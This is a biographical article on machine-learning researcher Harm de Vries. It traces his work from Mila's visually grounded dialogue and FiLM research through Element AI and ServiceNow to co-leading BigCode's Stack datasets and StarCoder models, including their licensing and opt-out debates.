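# Harm de Vries: his career from Mila to ServiceNow Research and BigCode

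## Who is Harm de Vries, and where has he worked?

Harm de Vries is a machine-learning researcher who co-leads BigCode, an open collaboration that built AI models for writing computer programs. He worked in Montréal, first at the Université de Montréal and its AI institute, Mila, then at a start-up called Element AI, and then at the research arm of ServiceNow, the American software company that bought Element AI. From 2022 he led BigCode with Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Another Harm de Vries is a Dutch venture capitalist at Innovation Industries.

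Most of the evidence about de Vries's career comes from the affiliations that he and his co-authors listed on their papers. These show where he worked at a given date but rarely his job title, and they leave the dates of his moves uncertain, in one case by more than a year.

### Montréal and Mila

The bibliography site csauthors, on its page *Harm de Vries*, lists at least 33 papers under his name from 2014 to 2024. The earliest, *Parametric nonlinear regression models for dike monitoring systems* (de Vries, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2014), relates the water level beside a sea dike in Boston, England, to the pressure that sensors measured inside the dike, so that unusual readings would stand out. Only the site's grouping of papers under one name links this work to the Montréal researcher, and de Vries is among the most common Dutch surnames, so where he studied before Montréal is unconfirmed.

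The earliest firm evidence of de Vries in Montréal is from 2016, when he, Memisevic and Courville all gave the Université de Montréal as their affiliation in *Deep Learning Vector Quantization*. He was also one of 112 co-authors on a paper that year about Theano, a programming tool for neural networks that came out of the Montréal laboratory, according to his page on dblp, a standard computer science bibliography. He may have arrived sooner, since csauthors also lists papers of his from 2015.

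The laboratory was Mila, which Yoshua Bengio started at the Université de Montréal in 1993. It has since grown into an institute that brings together machine-learning researchers from that university, McGill and other Québec institutions. Aaron Courville, the 2016 co-author, is a founding member of Mila and wrote a widely used deep learning textbook with Bengio and Ian Goodfellow, according to Mila's page *Aaron Courville*.

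Three more papers from the next two years, all on connecting language with images or places, list de Vries at Mila. Perez, de Vries and colleagues (2017) gave his affiliation in July 2017 as MILA, as the institute then wrote its name. In July 2018 he was first author of *Talk the Walk* (de Vries, Shuster and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a navigation game in New York streets, which also lists him at MILA. His five co-authors all worked at Facebook AI Research, which is evidence of a collaboration with Facebook but not of a job there. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) still listed him at Mila in November 2018.

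The researcher on language and images and the leader of BigCode are the same man. De Vries's email address on the 2017 paper uses a web domain in his own name, and the Hugging Face profile *Harm de Vries*, which has articles about BigCode's models, links to the same domain.

His degree is harder to establish. Mila's directory entry, *Harm de Vries*, lists him under "Alumni" with a list of publications, but gives no degree, thesis title, year or supervisor. Several years of papers from one laboratory suggest a doctorate, and Courville would be the natural guess for his supervisor, since dblp lists about a dozen works they wrote together between 2016 and 2021.

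But steady co-authorship with Courville is weak evidence that he supervised de Vries. Florian Strub, a doctoral student at Lille, wrote half a dozen of those papers with him and de Vries, yet the title page of Strub's thesis, *Multimodal and Interactive Models for Visually Grounded Language Learning* (2020), lists Olivier Pietquin and Jérémie Mary as his supervisors. Courville was an examiner. The title and year of any thesis by de Vries, and Courville's part in it, are unconfirmed.

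### Element AI and ServiceNow

Sometime between November 2018 and July 2020, de Vries moved to Element AI, a Montréal start-up that Bengio and others founded in 2016 to build AI products for other businesses. It had close ties to Mila. Dzmitry Bahdanau, the lead author of the November 2018 paper, already listed both Mila and Element AI as his affiliations on that paper.

By July 2020, de Vries had moved to Element AI. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) lists him and Bahdanau there, with company email addresses, and Christopher Manning at Stanford. The three criticised research on conversational interfaces for relying on tasks that no real user would have. One of their examples was a guessing game that de Vries had helped create at Mila.

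In November 2020, ServiceNow announced that it would buy de Vries's employer, Element AI, and it completed the purchase in January 2021. ServiceNow is a California-based company that sells cloud software large organisations use for routine internal work, such as handling requests to the IT department. Element AI's researchers became the core of ServiceNow's research group, which appears in print as both ServiceNow Research and ServiceNow AI Research.

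De Vries seems to have moved to ServiceNow when it bought the company. ServiceNow AI Research's *Harm de Vries* lists only three papers, one each from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and gives no job title or starting date. The oldest, on turning plain-language questions into database queries, appeared in the year the purchase closed. That is consistent with him continuing his work under a new employer name, but it doesn't prove that he had no gap between the two jobs.

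### Code language models and BigCode

The third paper on ServiceNow's list belongs to a different line of work. It describes SantaCoder, an early set of models from BigCode, and the collaboration's progress up to December 2022. From this point on, de Vries's public record is almost entirely about code language models.

A language model is a program that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. The model takes in a series of tokens and returns a probability for every token that could come next. If a programmer writing a function to add two numbers, *a* and *b*, has typed "return a +", a good model will give "b" most of the probability. To write longer text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A code language model is a large language model trained mainly on source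 code. Programmers use it to complete, write or explain programs.

The model computes the probabilities in a long calculation. Its parameters are the numbers in that calculation that are set by training, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. They start out close to random. The training software shows the model real text, looks up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that came next, and computes a penalty of −ln *p*. The penalty is zero if the model was certain of the right token, 0.69 if it gave that token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The software then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole training set.

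The makers of a model choose both its number of parameters and its number of training tokens, and they can trade one against the other. The ratio varies widely among BigCode's own models. StarCoderBase, from 2023, had 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, or about 65 per parameter. The smallest StarCoder2 model, from 2024, had 3 billion parameters and was trained on at least 3.3 trillion tokens, or at least 1,100 per parameter. The smaller model still outperformed StarCoderBase in BigCode's tests, according to the summary of the project's paper that Mila reproduces. The extra training can't explain all of the improvement, because BigCode had also assembled a new and more varied dataset in between.

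Small models are cheaper to run because the computing needed for each token of output grows with the number of parameters. In a 2023 blog post, "Go smol or go home?", De Vries argued for training smaller models for longer.

DEVOPSdigest's *ServiceNow, Hugging Face, and NVIDIA Release StarCoder2* (28 February 2024) gives the clearest statement of his position, calling him "lead of ServiceNow's StarCoder2 development team, and co‑lead of BigCode". BigCode, which he led with von Werra, was a joint venture with ServiceNow and Hugging Face as stewards and outside volunteers in its working groups. Within the project, the ServiceNow team trained the 3-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2, while Hugging Face trained the 7-billion version and the chip maker NVIDIA the 15-billion one.

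### The last dated trace

The latest dated source for de Vries's employer is *SelfCodeAlign* (Wei, Cassano and colleagues, October 2024), which lists him at ServiceNow Research. He is one of ten authors, and the paper does not specify his contribution.

The project dealt with instruction tuning, which comes after the training described above. A model trained only to predict source code can continue a program but is poor at following requests, so developers train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses. These pairs are hard to obtain because hiring people to write them is expensive, and the companies that own the strongest models may forbid others to train on those models' output.

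Wei and colleagues had the model write its own pairs of tasks and solutions. They began with 250,000 well-documented Python functions from The Stack, BigCode's collection of code whose licenses let others copy and change it under few conditions. The model named the programming concepts in each function, invented a new task around them, and wrote several solutions with tests. The researchers ran the tests in an isolated environment and kept one passing solution for each task, which left about 74,000 pairs.

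They tried the method on CodeQwen1.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. On HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems with automatic tests, the model solved 45.7% at the first attempt before the extra training and 67.1% after it. CodeLlama-70B-Instruct, ten times as large, solved 65.2%. That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it was, since CodeQwen's own developers had an instruction-tuned version that reached 77.7%, with training data they did not disclose. The method's advantage was that the whole recipe for this stage of training was open to inspection and free of other companies' restrictions, in keeping with BigCode's aims.

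The sources confirm de Vries's posts at ServiceNow and BigCode for 2024, but not where he has worked since. His Hugging Face profile lists no employer, and the ServiceNow page lists no papers after 2023. The csauthors list ends in 2024, but it is undated, so it is weak evidence that he has stopped publishing. None of these sources shows that he still holds either post at the end of 2026.

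## What did he study before he turned to code models?

Before BigCode, de Vries worked mostly on language grounding, tying the meaning of words to something outside text, such as objects in an image. At Mila he helped create a guessing game about photographs and a method that lets a question change how a neural network processes an image. At Element AI and ServiceNow he studied whether good results on language-grounding tests carry over to new sentences and real users. He also co-organised the ViGIL workshops on visually grounded interaction and language.

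### A guessing game about photographs

In GuessWhat?!, two players look at the same photograph. The software assigns an object in it to one player, the oracle. The other, the questioner, tries to identify the object by asking questions that the oracle answers with yes, no or "not applicable". When the questioner is ready to guess, the software reveals a list of the objects in the picture and the questioner picks one.

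In one game, the questioner first asked whether the object was a person (no) and whether someone was wearing or holding it (yes). The questioner then learned that it was a snowboard, but not the red one. The fifth question was whether the person in blue was holding it, and the oracle said yes. To answer that, a machine has to find the person by the colour of their clothes and then work out which board they have.

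De Vries led the project, with Florian Strub, Olivier Pietquin, Hugo Larochelle, Aaron Courville and Sarath Chandar as co-authors. Researchers had no automatic measure of dialogue quality that agreed well with human judgement. A game was attractive partly because they could easily score a conversation by checking whether the questioner found the object.

For *GuessWhat?!*, De Vries, Pietquin and colleagues (2016) hired more than 10,000 players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The players produced 155,280 dialogues with 821,889 questions about 66,537 photographs, and found the object in 84.6% of games. With 16 objects, an ideal questioner would halve the candidates each time and need four questions, while naming them one by one could take 15. People fell between the two, asking 5.2 questions per game on average.

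The team then trained a neural network for each part of the game. The best oracle network answered 21.5% of questions about new photographs incorrectly, compared with 50.9% for always answering no. It used only the question and the object's category and position, without the photograph. When the researchers added the object's pixels, the error rose slightly, to 22.1%. A guesser network that read dialogues between people picked the wrong object 38.7% of the time, while human players were wrong in 9.2% of finished games. When a third network generated the questions and the oracle network answered them, the guesser's error rose to 53.2%.

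That third network had learned to imitate human questions word by word, and nothing in its training rewarded it for finding the object. In *End-to-end optimization of goal-driven and visually grounded dialogue systems* (2017), a team led by Strub and including de Vries trained it further on whole games, using reinforcement learning. The oracle and guesser networks stayed fixed, and the questioner received a reward *r* of 1 if the guesser then picked the right object and 0 if it didn't. A small extra network predicted the expected reward, *b*. Training then made every word the questioner had chosen more or less likely, in proportion to *r* − *b*. If *b* was 0.4, a win pushed the words of that game up with a weight of 0.6, and a loss pushed them down with a weight of 0.4.

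On new photographs, the questioner's success rate rose from about 38% to 52% of games, or from 45.0% to 62.0% of the human rate of 84.4%. The gain is smaller compared with a better version of the original network, which searched for its most probable question instead of drawing words at random and reached 53.0% of the human rate.

The retrained questioner stopped after 4.1 questions on average, although the reward contained no penalty for long games. It also favoured questions about categories and positions, the only information the oracle network had about an object. Some of the improvement therefore came from adapting to the oracle's limits, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the questioner would do with a person. Other researchers also used the game, and *Learning Goal-Oriented Visual Dialog via Tempered Policy Gradient* (2018) tested a different form of reinforcement learning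 on it.

### Letting the question steer the vision

An oracle that does best without the image has not learned much about connecting words to what an image shows. Part of the problem was the standard design for answering questions about images. One network processed the image, another processed the question, and the system combined their results only at the end, so the image network did the same work whether the question was about colour or position.

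In *Modulating early visual processing by language* (2017), De Vries, Strub and colleagues used a question about an image to adjust how a neural network processed that image, starting from the network's first layers. De Vries and Strub contributed equally. The work was motivated partly by neuroscience experiments that had found that hearing a word changes the brain's early response to a picture.

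An image network turns a picture into feature maps, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a texture, appears at each place. Many networks rescale each map to a standard range, multiply it by a number γ and add a number β. Each map's γ and β normally stay fixed after training. In the new method, a small network computed a change to each γ and β from the question, and the researchers left the rest of the image network unchanged. The γ and β values make up less than 1% of the image network's parameters.

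With this change, the picture finally helped the GuessWhat?! oracle, whose error fell to 19.5%, from 21.5% for the version that used only category and position. On VQA, a large set of questions about photographs, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 60.8%. The evidence that *early* processing matters is weaker than the title suggests. In a test where the oracle saw only a crop of the object, steering the last of the network's four stages cut the error from 29.9% to 26.4%, and steering all four lowered it only slightly more, to 25.1%.

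Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, turned the method into something simpler and more general. Ethan Perez led this paper, and de Vries was the third of five authors. FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, does not depend on the rescaling step. A network reads the question, computes a γ and a β for each feature map *F*, and replaces the map with

γ*F* + β.

Suppose a map has the values 0.2, 1 and 3 at three places in the image. If the question produces γ = 2 and β = −1, the values become −0.6, 1 and 5. The next step in the network sets negative numbers to zero, which leaves 0, 1 and 5, so the weak response disappears and the strong one grows. Another question might produce γ = −1 and β = 1. The values then become 0.8, 0 and −2, and the next step leaves 0.8, 0 and 0, so only the place where the pattern was weakest still has a positive value. If γ and β are both zero, every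 value in the map becomes zero.

Perez and his co-authors tested FiLM on CLEVR, a benchmark of computer-generated questions about simple 3D scenes, such as how many green objects are the same size as the green metal block. FiLM got 2.3% of answers wrong, compared with 7.4% for people. The best earlier method that learned only from images, questions and answers got 4.5% wrong, and one that also trained on step-by-step programs for working out each answer got 3.1% wrong.

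The model's accuracy depended mostly on the scaling. When the researchers replaced each γ in the trained model with its average over the training questions, accuracy fell by 65.4 percentage points, but doing the same with β lowered it by only 1 point.

FiLM did much worse when people wrote their own questions about CLEVR scenes, answering 56.6% correctly, or 75.9% after extra training on such questions. Some of the questions used words that aren't in CLEVR, so the results couldn't show whether the model had trouble with familiar words in a new order.

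### Familiar words in new combinations

That ability is systematic generalisation, which means handling new combinations of words and constructions that each appeared separately in training. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalization in a situated agent* (2019) repeats a classic example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, that anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John", even if they have never heard it.

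Several models had scored 97–99% on CLEVR, which suggested that they could answer any question built from its vocabulary and grammar. *CLOSURE* (2019), led by Dzmitry Bahdanau with de Vries as second author, tested this with seven new kinds of question.

All seven used phrases such as "the same size as the brown cube", which CLEVR contains only in certain kinds of question. A CLEVR question might be about the colour of another cube that is the same size as the brown one, or about whether the thing in front of the yellow object has the same colour as the cylinder. CLOSURE combines the two, as in a question about whether another object the same size as the grey cylinder has the same colour as the shiny block. CLEVR's question generator could not have produced that question, although all its parts are familiar from CLEVR.

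The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models. MAC, like FiLM, goes directly from image and question to answer. NS-VQA translates the question into a short program and runs it on a list of the objects in the scene.

| New combination | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same as" phrase with a position phrase inside it | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| Position phrase with a "same as" phrase inside it | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 |
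| Comparison using a "same as" phrase | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 |
| Comparison using a "same as" phrase and a position phrase | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 |
| "And" between a position phrase and a "same as" phrase | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 |
| "Or" between a simple description and a "same as" phrase | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 |
| "Or" between a position phrase and a "same as" phrase | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 |

The first four kinds of question have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score 50%, and FiLM's scores in the sixties are not far above that. NS-VQA's failures are easier to trace. They came from translating questions into programs, the only part of the model that learned from the questions. Results also varied between training runs of the same model, with standard deviations of up to 28 points.

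An existing neural module network didn't solve the problem either. These networks have a separate trained component for each step of a program, so in principle the components should work in any order. But even when the researchers supplied the correct program, the network did worse in six of the seven tests than it had on similar CLEVR questions. An earlier study by Bahdanau, de Vries and others had found that such a network could generalise perfectly on much simpler questions, and the team could not explain the difference. Their own version, whose components passed each other a short list of numbers instead of a whole grid, held up in almost every test.

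The models did much better after the researchers added 36 questions of each new kind, with the correct programs, to the training data. NS-VQA scored about 100% on all seven tests, and MAC, which uses no programs, scored between 81% and 99%. This showed that the models could handle the new combinations, but had not learned to do so from CLEVR alone.

These scores are out of date because transformers trained on language and images together have replaced this generation of models, starting with systems such as VisualBERT and LXMERT. *Visio-Linguistic Brain Encoding* (2022) describes those two systems as learning a joint representation of language and images.

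### Tests that resemble real use

A model could pass every CLOSURE test and still have no practical use, because people don't need answers about coloured blocks. De Vries took up this problem in the 2020 paper on language user interfaces, systems that people operate by talking or typing in ordinary language. He was first author, with Bahdanau and Manning as co-authors.

They argued that research on these interfaces had low ecological validity, a term from psychology for how well findings hold in naturally occurring situations. Deep learning needs a lot of data, and realistic conversations are expensive to collect, so researchers had settled for cheaper data that differed from real use. An improvement on such data might not make any product better.

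De Vries and colleagues proposed a procedure with four steps. Researchers should first find people who would benefit from a language interface for some task. They should then record those people doing the task while a hidden or known human operator, the "wizard", plays the part of the machine. The third step is to train a model on the recordings, and the last is to have people from the same group use it and judge it. They found five common departures from this ideal:

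- Some benchmarks use artificial language. Templates generate CLEVR's questions, and they cover few of the ways in which people refer back to things with words like "them".
- Some, like GuessWhat?!, set tasks that no one has outside the experiment.
- Some collect data from the wrong people. VQA's creators had blind users partly in mind, but took their questions from sighted workers whom they had told to stump a "smart robot".
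- Some give participants a script. In MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about booking hotels and restaurants, people sometimes copied the odd wording of their instructions.
- Some allow only one question. Google's Natural Questions comes from real searches, but leaves out any follow-up.

The best evidence is for the fault of building benchmarks with the wrong users. The VizWiz project collected photographs that blind people had taken with their phones and the questions they asked about them. About a fifth of the questions required reading text in the image, many photographs were too poor to provide an answer, and models built for VQA struggled. For the other faults, de Vries and his co-authors relied mostly on telling examples. They didn't measure how much of the progress on each benchmark would fail to carry over to real use, and they acknowledged that the consequences were unclear.

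They also criticised how researchers score conversations. The usual test gives a model the correct conversation so far and checks only its next reply, so it can't show whether the model would recover from its own mistakes.

They wrote that artificial tasks such as games could still be a good place to try out new ideas, but that small improvements on them were of little use. Because realistic data is so expensive, they suggested starting with realistic tests and continuing to train on cheaper data. They also suggested building an interface to government statistics, which might attract many real users.

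De Vries later co-wrote *The StatCan Dialogue Dataset* (Lu, Reddy and de Vries, 2023), which used live chats from the website of Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency. The dataset has 19,379 conversation turns, in English or French, between the agency's staff and people looking for data tables. Xing Han Lu led the work as a visiting researcher at ServiceNow, and Siva Reddy is a researcher at McGill and Mila.

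The chats are messier than benchmark questions. One visitor wanted quarterly figures on housing starts in British Columbia. The agent asked what housing starts were, the visitor explained, and the agent offered monthly figures on building permits instead.

The researchers trained models to search more than 5,000 tables for the one the agent had sent. On English chats, the best model ranked the right table first in 15.7% of cases and among the top 20 in 56.3%. Another model, which wrote the agent's replies, gave the right table title in at most 10.8% of the cases where the agent had shared one.

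Models also did clearly worse on the test chats, which all came from the last six months of the collection period, than on earlier chats they hadn't trained on. By then the agency had published new tables, and visitors had become more interested in business and health and less in pensions and population. Realistic data exposed this problem, which an invented task could easily hide.

The project fixed most of the faults on the 2020 list by using long conversations with real users who had real needs. It didn't reach the fourth step, because Lu and colleagues scored their models automatically, one reply at a time, and did not have visitors to the website try them. De Vries had not entirely given up simulated tasks. He and Reddy had helped create TopiOCQA, a 2022 dataset that the StatCan paper lists among those that relied on paid workers with simulated needs.

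### From questions to database queries

De Vries's earlier work closest to code, on text-to-SQL models, began in 2020 at Element AI. Companies keep much of their information in databases, and retrieving it usually requires SQL, a query language. Text-to-SQL models write these queries from questions in ordinary language. Given "How many singers are from France?", a model should produce something like `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM singer WHERE country = 'France'`. It must also work on databases that were not in its training data.

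*DuoRAT* (2020) examined how much of the complexity in such models was necessary. Torsten Scholak and Raymond Li led the project equally, with Bahdanau, de Vries and Chris Pal as co-authors. They rebuilt a leading model, RAT-SQL, from simpler parts. Their version trained in about two days instead of six and did about as well, matching the structure of the correct query for 68.7% of the questions in a standard test set, compared with 69.7% for RAT-SQL. On a corrected version of the test set, the simpler model scored 69.9%.

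The researchers then removed one component at a time. Removing a hand-written rule that matched words in the question to the names of tables and columns lowered the score by only about 1 point, apparently because the model already contained BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text, which could make those connections itself. Removing the rule that matched words to the *contents* of the database, such as "France", lowered it by about 2.4 points. The score fell to 63.2% without the grammar that restricted the model to valid SQL, and to 60.0% without the information about which columns belonged to which table.

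The main test set was Spider, which de Vries had criticised three months earlier because computer science students who didn't need the answers had written its questions. Scholak and his co-authors acknowledged that the questions' wording was unnaturally close to the SQL, and also tested the model on four other collections of questions. On those, between 31% and 55% of its queries returned the right result.

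Scholak and colleagues expected the name-matching rule to matter even less as language models got larger and were trained on more data. They planned to simplify the system further by starting from a model already trained to both read and write text.

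## What did he do as co-lead of BigCode?

De Vries helped start BigCode and led it with von Werra. Under them, the project released two large collections of source code, The Stack and The Stack v2, and three generations of code language models: SantaCoder, StarCoder and StarCoder2. It also tried, with mixed success, to give programmers some say over whether their code went into the training data.

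### From Utrecht to the launch

The idea for BigCode came from a conversation de Vries started in Utrecht with Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. De Vries proposed that their two companies lead an open collaboration on code language models, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023). He is one of the card's nine authors, so this is partly his own account. ServiceNow, his employer, gives the same account in *BigCode, from research to product*.

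De Vries and Wolf modeled BigCode on BigScience, a year-long workshop in which hundreds of researchers built a large multilingual language model, released in July 2022. They wanted to build a code model the same way. OpenAI sold access to its code model, Codex, without releasing it, and other developers released their models but not the training data. Researchers therefore couldn't reproduce the results, and programmers couldn't find out whether a model had been trained on their code.

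The two companies announced BigCode on 26 September 2022. They had first planned a 12-billion-parameter model to match Codex, but by the launch they were aiming for 15 billion. ServiceNow had started on the data much earlier. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) downloaded the source code for *The Stack* between November 2021 and June 2022, so the project's first product was largely complete before its community formed.

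### Who ran it, and what de Vries did himself

De Vries and von Werra led the steering committee, which set the research strategy and publication plans. Working groups on subjects such as training, evaluation and legal questions did much of the work, and any member could join them. If a group couldn't agree, its leader tried to settle the matter, and the committee decided as a last resort.

Membership was open to people with a professional research background and time to spare. BigCode had 675 participants in May 2023 and more than 1,200 members by early 2024. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) report that only 417 of them were active in its online tools during the four months around StarCoder2's development. Hughes and colleagues estimated that ServiceNow and Hugging Face staff did the equivalent of six full-time jobs, and that volunteers gave at least as much time. The two companies also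 supplied the computers, so the community depended heavily on them.

De Vries and von Werra are the corresponding authors and the last two names on the papers about The Stack, SantaCoder, StarCoder and StarCoder2. In machine learning, the last places usually go to the people who led a project. The best evidence of what de Vries did day to day comes from Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SantaCoder*, who list contributors under eight headings. He appears under seven:

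- the model's licence
- removal of personal data
- the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens
- training and architecture
- opt-outs
- evaluation
- inference, or running the finished model

De Vries is listed under every heading except the one for the dataset, and von Werra is listed under all eight. The list doesn't show how much each person did, so it is evidence that de Vries was involved in almost everything, but not that any particular result was his.

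Lozhkov and colleagues call training small models for an unusually long time "Harm's law", after an analysis that de Vries shared in April 2023. They also named a set of maths and coding examples "Leandro's High-Quality dataset", after his co-lead.

These were the main releases:

| Release | Date | Size | Contents or training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | October 2022 | 3.1 TB | 30 programming languages |
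| The Stack v1.1 | December 2022 | 6.4 TB | 358 languages |
| SantaCoder | December 2022 | 1.1 billion parameters | 236 billion tokens of Python, Java and JavaScript |
| StarCoderBase | May 2023 | 15.5 billion parameters | 1 trillion tokens, more than 80 languages |
| StarCoder | May 2023 | 15.5 billion parameters | StarCoderBase plus 35 billion tokens of Python |
| The Stack v2 | February 2024 | 67.5 TB before cleaning | 619 languages |
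| StarCoder2 | February 2024 | 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters | 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens |

### Could permissive code be enough?

To build The Stack, Kocetkov and colleagues took the names of 221 million repositories, or project folders, from a public log of activity on GitHub, a website where many programmers store and share code. They managed to download 137 million of the repositories, and only about a tenth of the files in them were unique.

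The team then looked for each repository's licence. The log listed a licence for 26 million repositories, and the team used a program to search the rest for licence texts. The team found no licence for more than 80% of all the repositories. It kept code under permissive licences and left out copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. For the 30 languages in the first release, this cut the collection from more than 29 TB to 3.1 TB.

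To measure the effect of this loss, they trained small models, with 350 million parameters, on different selections of Python code. They tested the models on HumanEval's 164 problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts passed. A model trained only on permissively licensed code solved 27.2%, well below the 36.3% solved by a Codex model of similar size.

The gap closed when the team removed near-copies as well as exact copies. They treated two files as near-copies if more than 85% of the distinct words across the pair appeared in both. This removed 38.6% of the permissive files, and the score rose to 37.0%. Permissive code alone could therefore match earlier results, at least for small models.

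Leaving out code without a permissive licence still meant that the model solved fewer problems. The team found late in the project that some training files contained the test problems. With those files removed, the model trained on permissively licensed code solved 36.0% of the problems, and a model trained on code under all licences solved 45.5%.

The licence labels were also unreliable. After the experiments, the team learned that it had classed three weaker copyleft licences as permissive, and removed the files under those licences, which were less than 0.5% of the Python data. Copying between projects was harder to deal with, because The Stack included a file if any repository containing it had a permissive licence. If a programmer pasted GPL code into a permissive project, that code could enter the dataset under the wrong label. Kocetkov and colleagues acknowledged this and asked users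 to report mistakes.

Most permissive licences have conditions too. Hughes and colleagues wrote that BigCode kept only licences without an attribution clause, since a model can't reliably attribute its output to the code it was trained on. The Stack's contents seem to contradict this. MIT and Apache 2.0, the two most common licences the team found, require copies to keep the copyright notice, and the dataset's own terms require users to respect attribution clauses.

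BigCode provided two tools for checking a model's output against the training data and finding the file that matching code came from. They help only if the programmer uses them, and they can't distinguish protected code from routine code.

### Letting developers opt out

Many programmers had chosen their licences before code language models existed. BigCode therefore let them remove their code, in a few steps:

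1. The developer enters a GitHub username on a web page called "Am I in The Stack", which lists any of their repositories in the dataset.
2. They send a removal request through their GitHub account, which confirms who they are.
3. BigCode leaves the code out of the next version and keeps a record so that it doesn't return.
4. People who download The Stack must agree to switch to newer versions as they appear.

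Few people asked BigCode to remove their code. Nine had done so by the first deadline, 31 October 2022, but that was only four days after The Stack's release and two weeks before BigCode introduced the search page. The number had reached 44 when the team prepared StarCoder's data. For StarCoder2, BigCode removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations.

The main objection is that an opt-out puts the burden on developers, who have to hear about the dataset, check it and act before a deadline. Those who miss the deadline can't remove their code from a finished model. Some who opted out told BigCode that it should have asked permission first, or that using their code without payment was unfair. An opt-out also covers only the developer's own repositories, so copies in other people's projects can stay in the dataset. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) acknowledged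 this problem and wrote that asking everyone for explicit consent would be difficult at such a scale.

BigCode also consulted 50 people in interviews and workshops in early 2023. Most were neutral or positive about models learning from their permissively licensed code, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. This is weak evidence of what programmers in general think, because the participants came mainly from North America and Europe, and some worked at the Alan Turing Institute, which employed one of the governance card's authors. The low number of opt-outs is also weak evidence of consent, because nobody knows how many developers had heard of the dataset.

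Public code often contains email addresses, passwords and secret keys for online services. For SantaCoder, BigCode searched for these with fixed text patterns, which found most email addresses but only about half of the keys. It then paid 1,399 people in 35 countries, through a crowd-work company, to mark personal data in 12,000 files, and trained a small model on their labels to find and mask such data. The model detected keys much better than the patterns had, but Li and colleagues warned that StarCoder might still output personal information.

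### SantaCoder and StarCoder

SantaCoder was a trial run for the larger model. Ben Allal and colleagues used it to test ways of choosing data, and were surprised that keeping only code from repositories with at least five stars, GitHub's version of a "like", lowered scores by 3 to 6 percentage points. The filter removed more than 60% of the data, but the model fell behind early in training, so the smaller dataset was probably not the only cause.

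They also trained the model to fill gaps. They cut some training files into three parts and moved the middle one to the end, so the model learned to write it from the text on both sides. This slightly lowered its scores on ordinary code writing, but programmers often need to insert code into an existing file. The finished model did better than InCoder, a model six times its size, in all three languages. Ben Allal and colleagues won the best-paper award at a 2023 workshop on deep learning for code.

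BigCode released StarCoder in May 2023. It matched or beat code-cushman-001, the OpenAI model BigCode had been targeting, although OpenAI had stronger models by then. Li and colleagues also found it better than the other open models that handled several programming languages.

BigCode released its models under an OpenRAIL licence, which lets anyone use, change and share them for free, including in commercial products. The licence forbids certain uses, such as generating malware, and people who pass on a model must attach similar restrictions and keep its documentation. Lozhkov and colleagues acknowledged that this wouldn't stop people who intended harm, and that developers can hardly take a model back after release. Li and colleagues defended openness, arguing that secret development concentrates power in a few rich organisations and makes outside checks harder. Their paper has 67 authors,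 so the argument can't be credited to de Vries alone.

### The Stack v2 and its critics

For The Stack v2, BigCode worked with Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code. It also relaxed its licence rule to include code with no licence, which is normally "all rights reserved" under copyright law. BigCode still excluded copyleft code, partly because it was unsure how the code's authors felt about training. Programmers who had never chosen a licence therefore had to opt out to keep their code from being included, while code under the GPL was excluded automatically. This weakened BigCode's earlier argument that an open licence shows a willingness to share.

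The largest StarCoder2 model matched or beat CodeLlama-34B, a model more than twice its size. DeepSeekCoder-33B was better at completing code in common languages, but worse at mathematics and at reasoning about what a program would do. The 7-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2 was disappointing, and Lozhkov and colleagues could not explain why.

In the companies' StarCoder2 announcement, carried by DEVOPSdigest, de Vries credited the model to open scientific collaboration and responsible practices with an "ethical data supply chain".

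A year later, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), two researchers at the University of Tennessee, found faults in that supply chain. In *Cracks in The Stack*, they compared The Stack v2 with an archive that records the history of almost all public code, looking for later versions of each file and the project where it first appeared.

About 17% of the 583 million files had a newer version, and about 17% of those newer versions appeared, from the programmer's note on the change, to fix a bug. So an estimated 3% of the collection was code that someone had already corrected. Jahanshahi and Mockus also examined the cleaned set of 87 million files that BigCode made for its two smaller models, including the 3-billion-parameter model that de Vries's team trained. In that set, 19,944 files, or about one in 4,400, had later versions that fixed a total of 6,947 different publicly listed security flaws.

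Their licence findings concern the 90 million files that appeared in more than one project. For two-thirds of these, BigCode had recorded a different source from the project where the file first appeared. About 2.9 million files, or 0.5% of the whole collection, came from projects with restrictive licences. BigCode had labelled about a million of those as permissive and the rest as having no licence. These figures show the scale of the copying problem that Kocetkov and colleagues had described in 2022.

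The figures are estimates. Jahanshahi and Mockus checked 20 of the supposed bug fixes by hand and found three that were not clearly fixes. Some files also have a different licence from the project around them. Jahanshahi and Mockus didn't test whether the flawed files made any model worse, and BigCode's security test suggests that the training data alone doesn't explain the flaws in the models' code. The 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models were trained on the same selection of source code, but 12% of the smaller model's working programs contained the security flaw being tested, compared with 40% of the larger model's.

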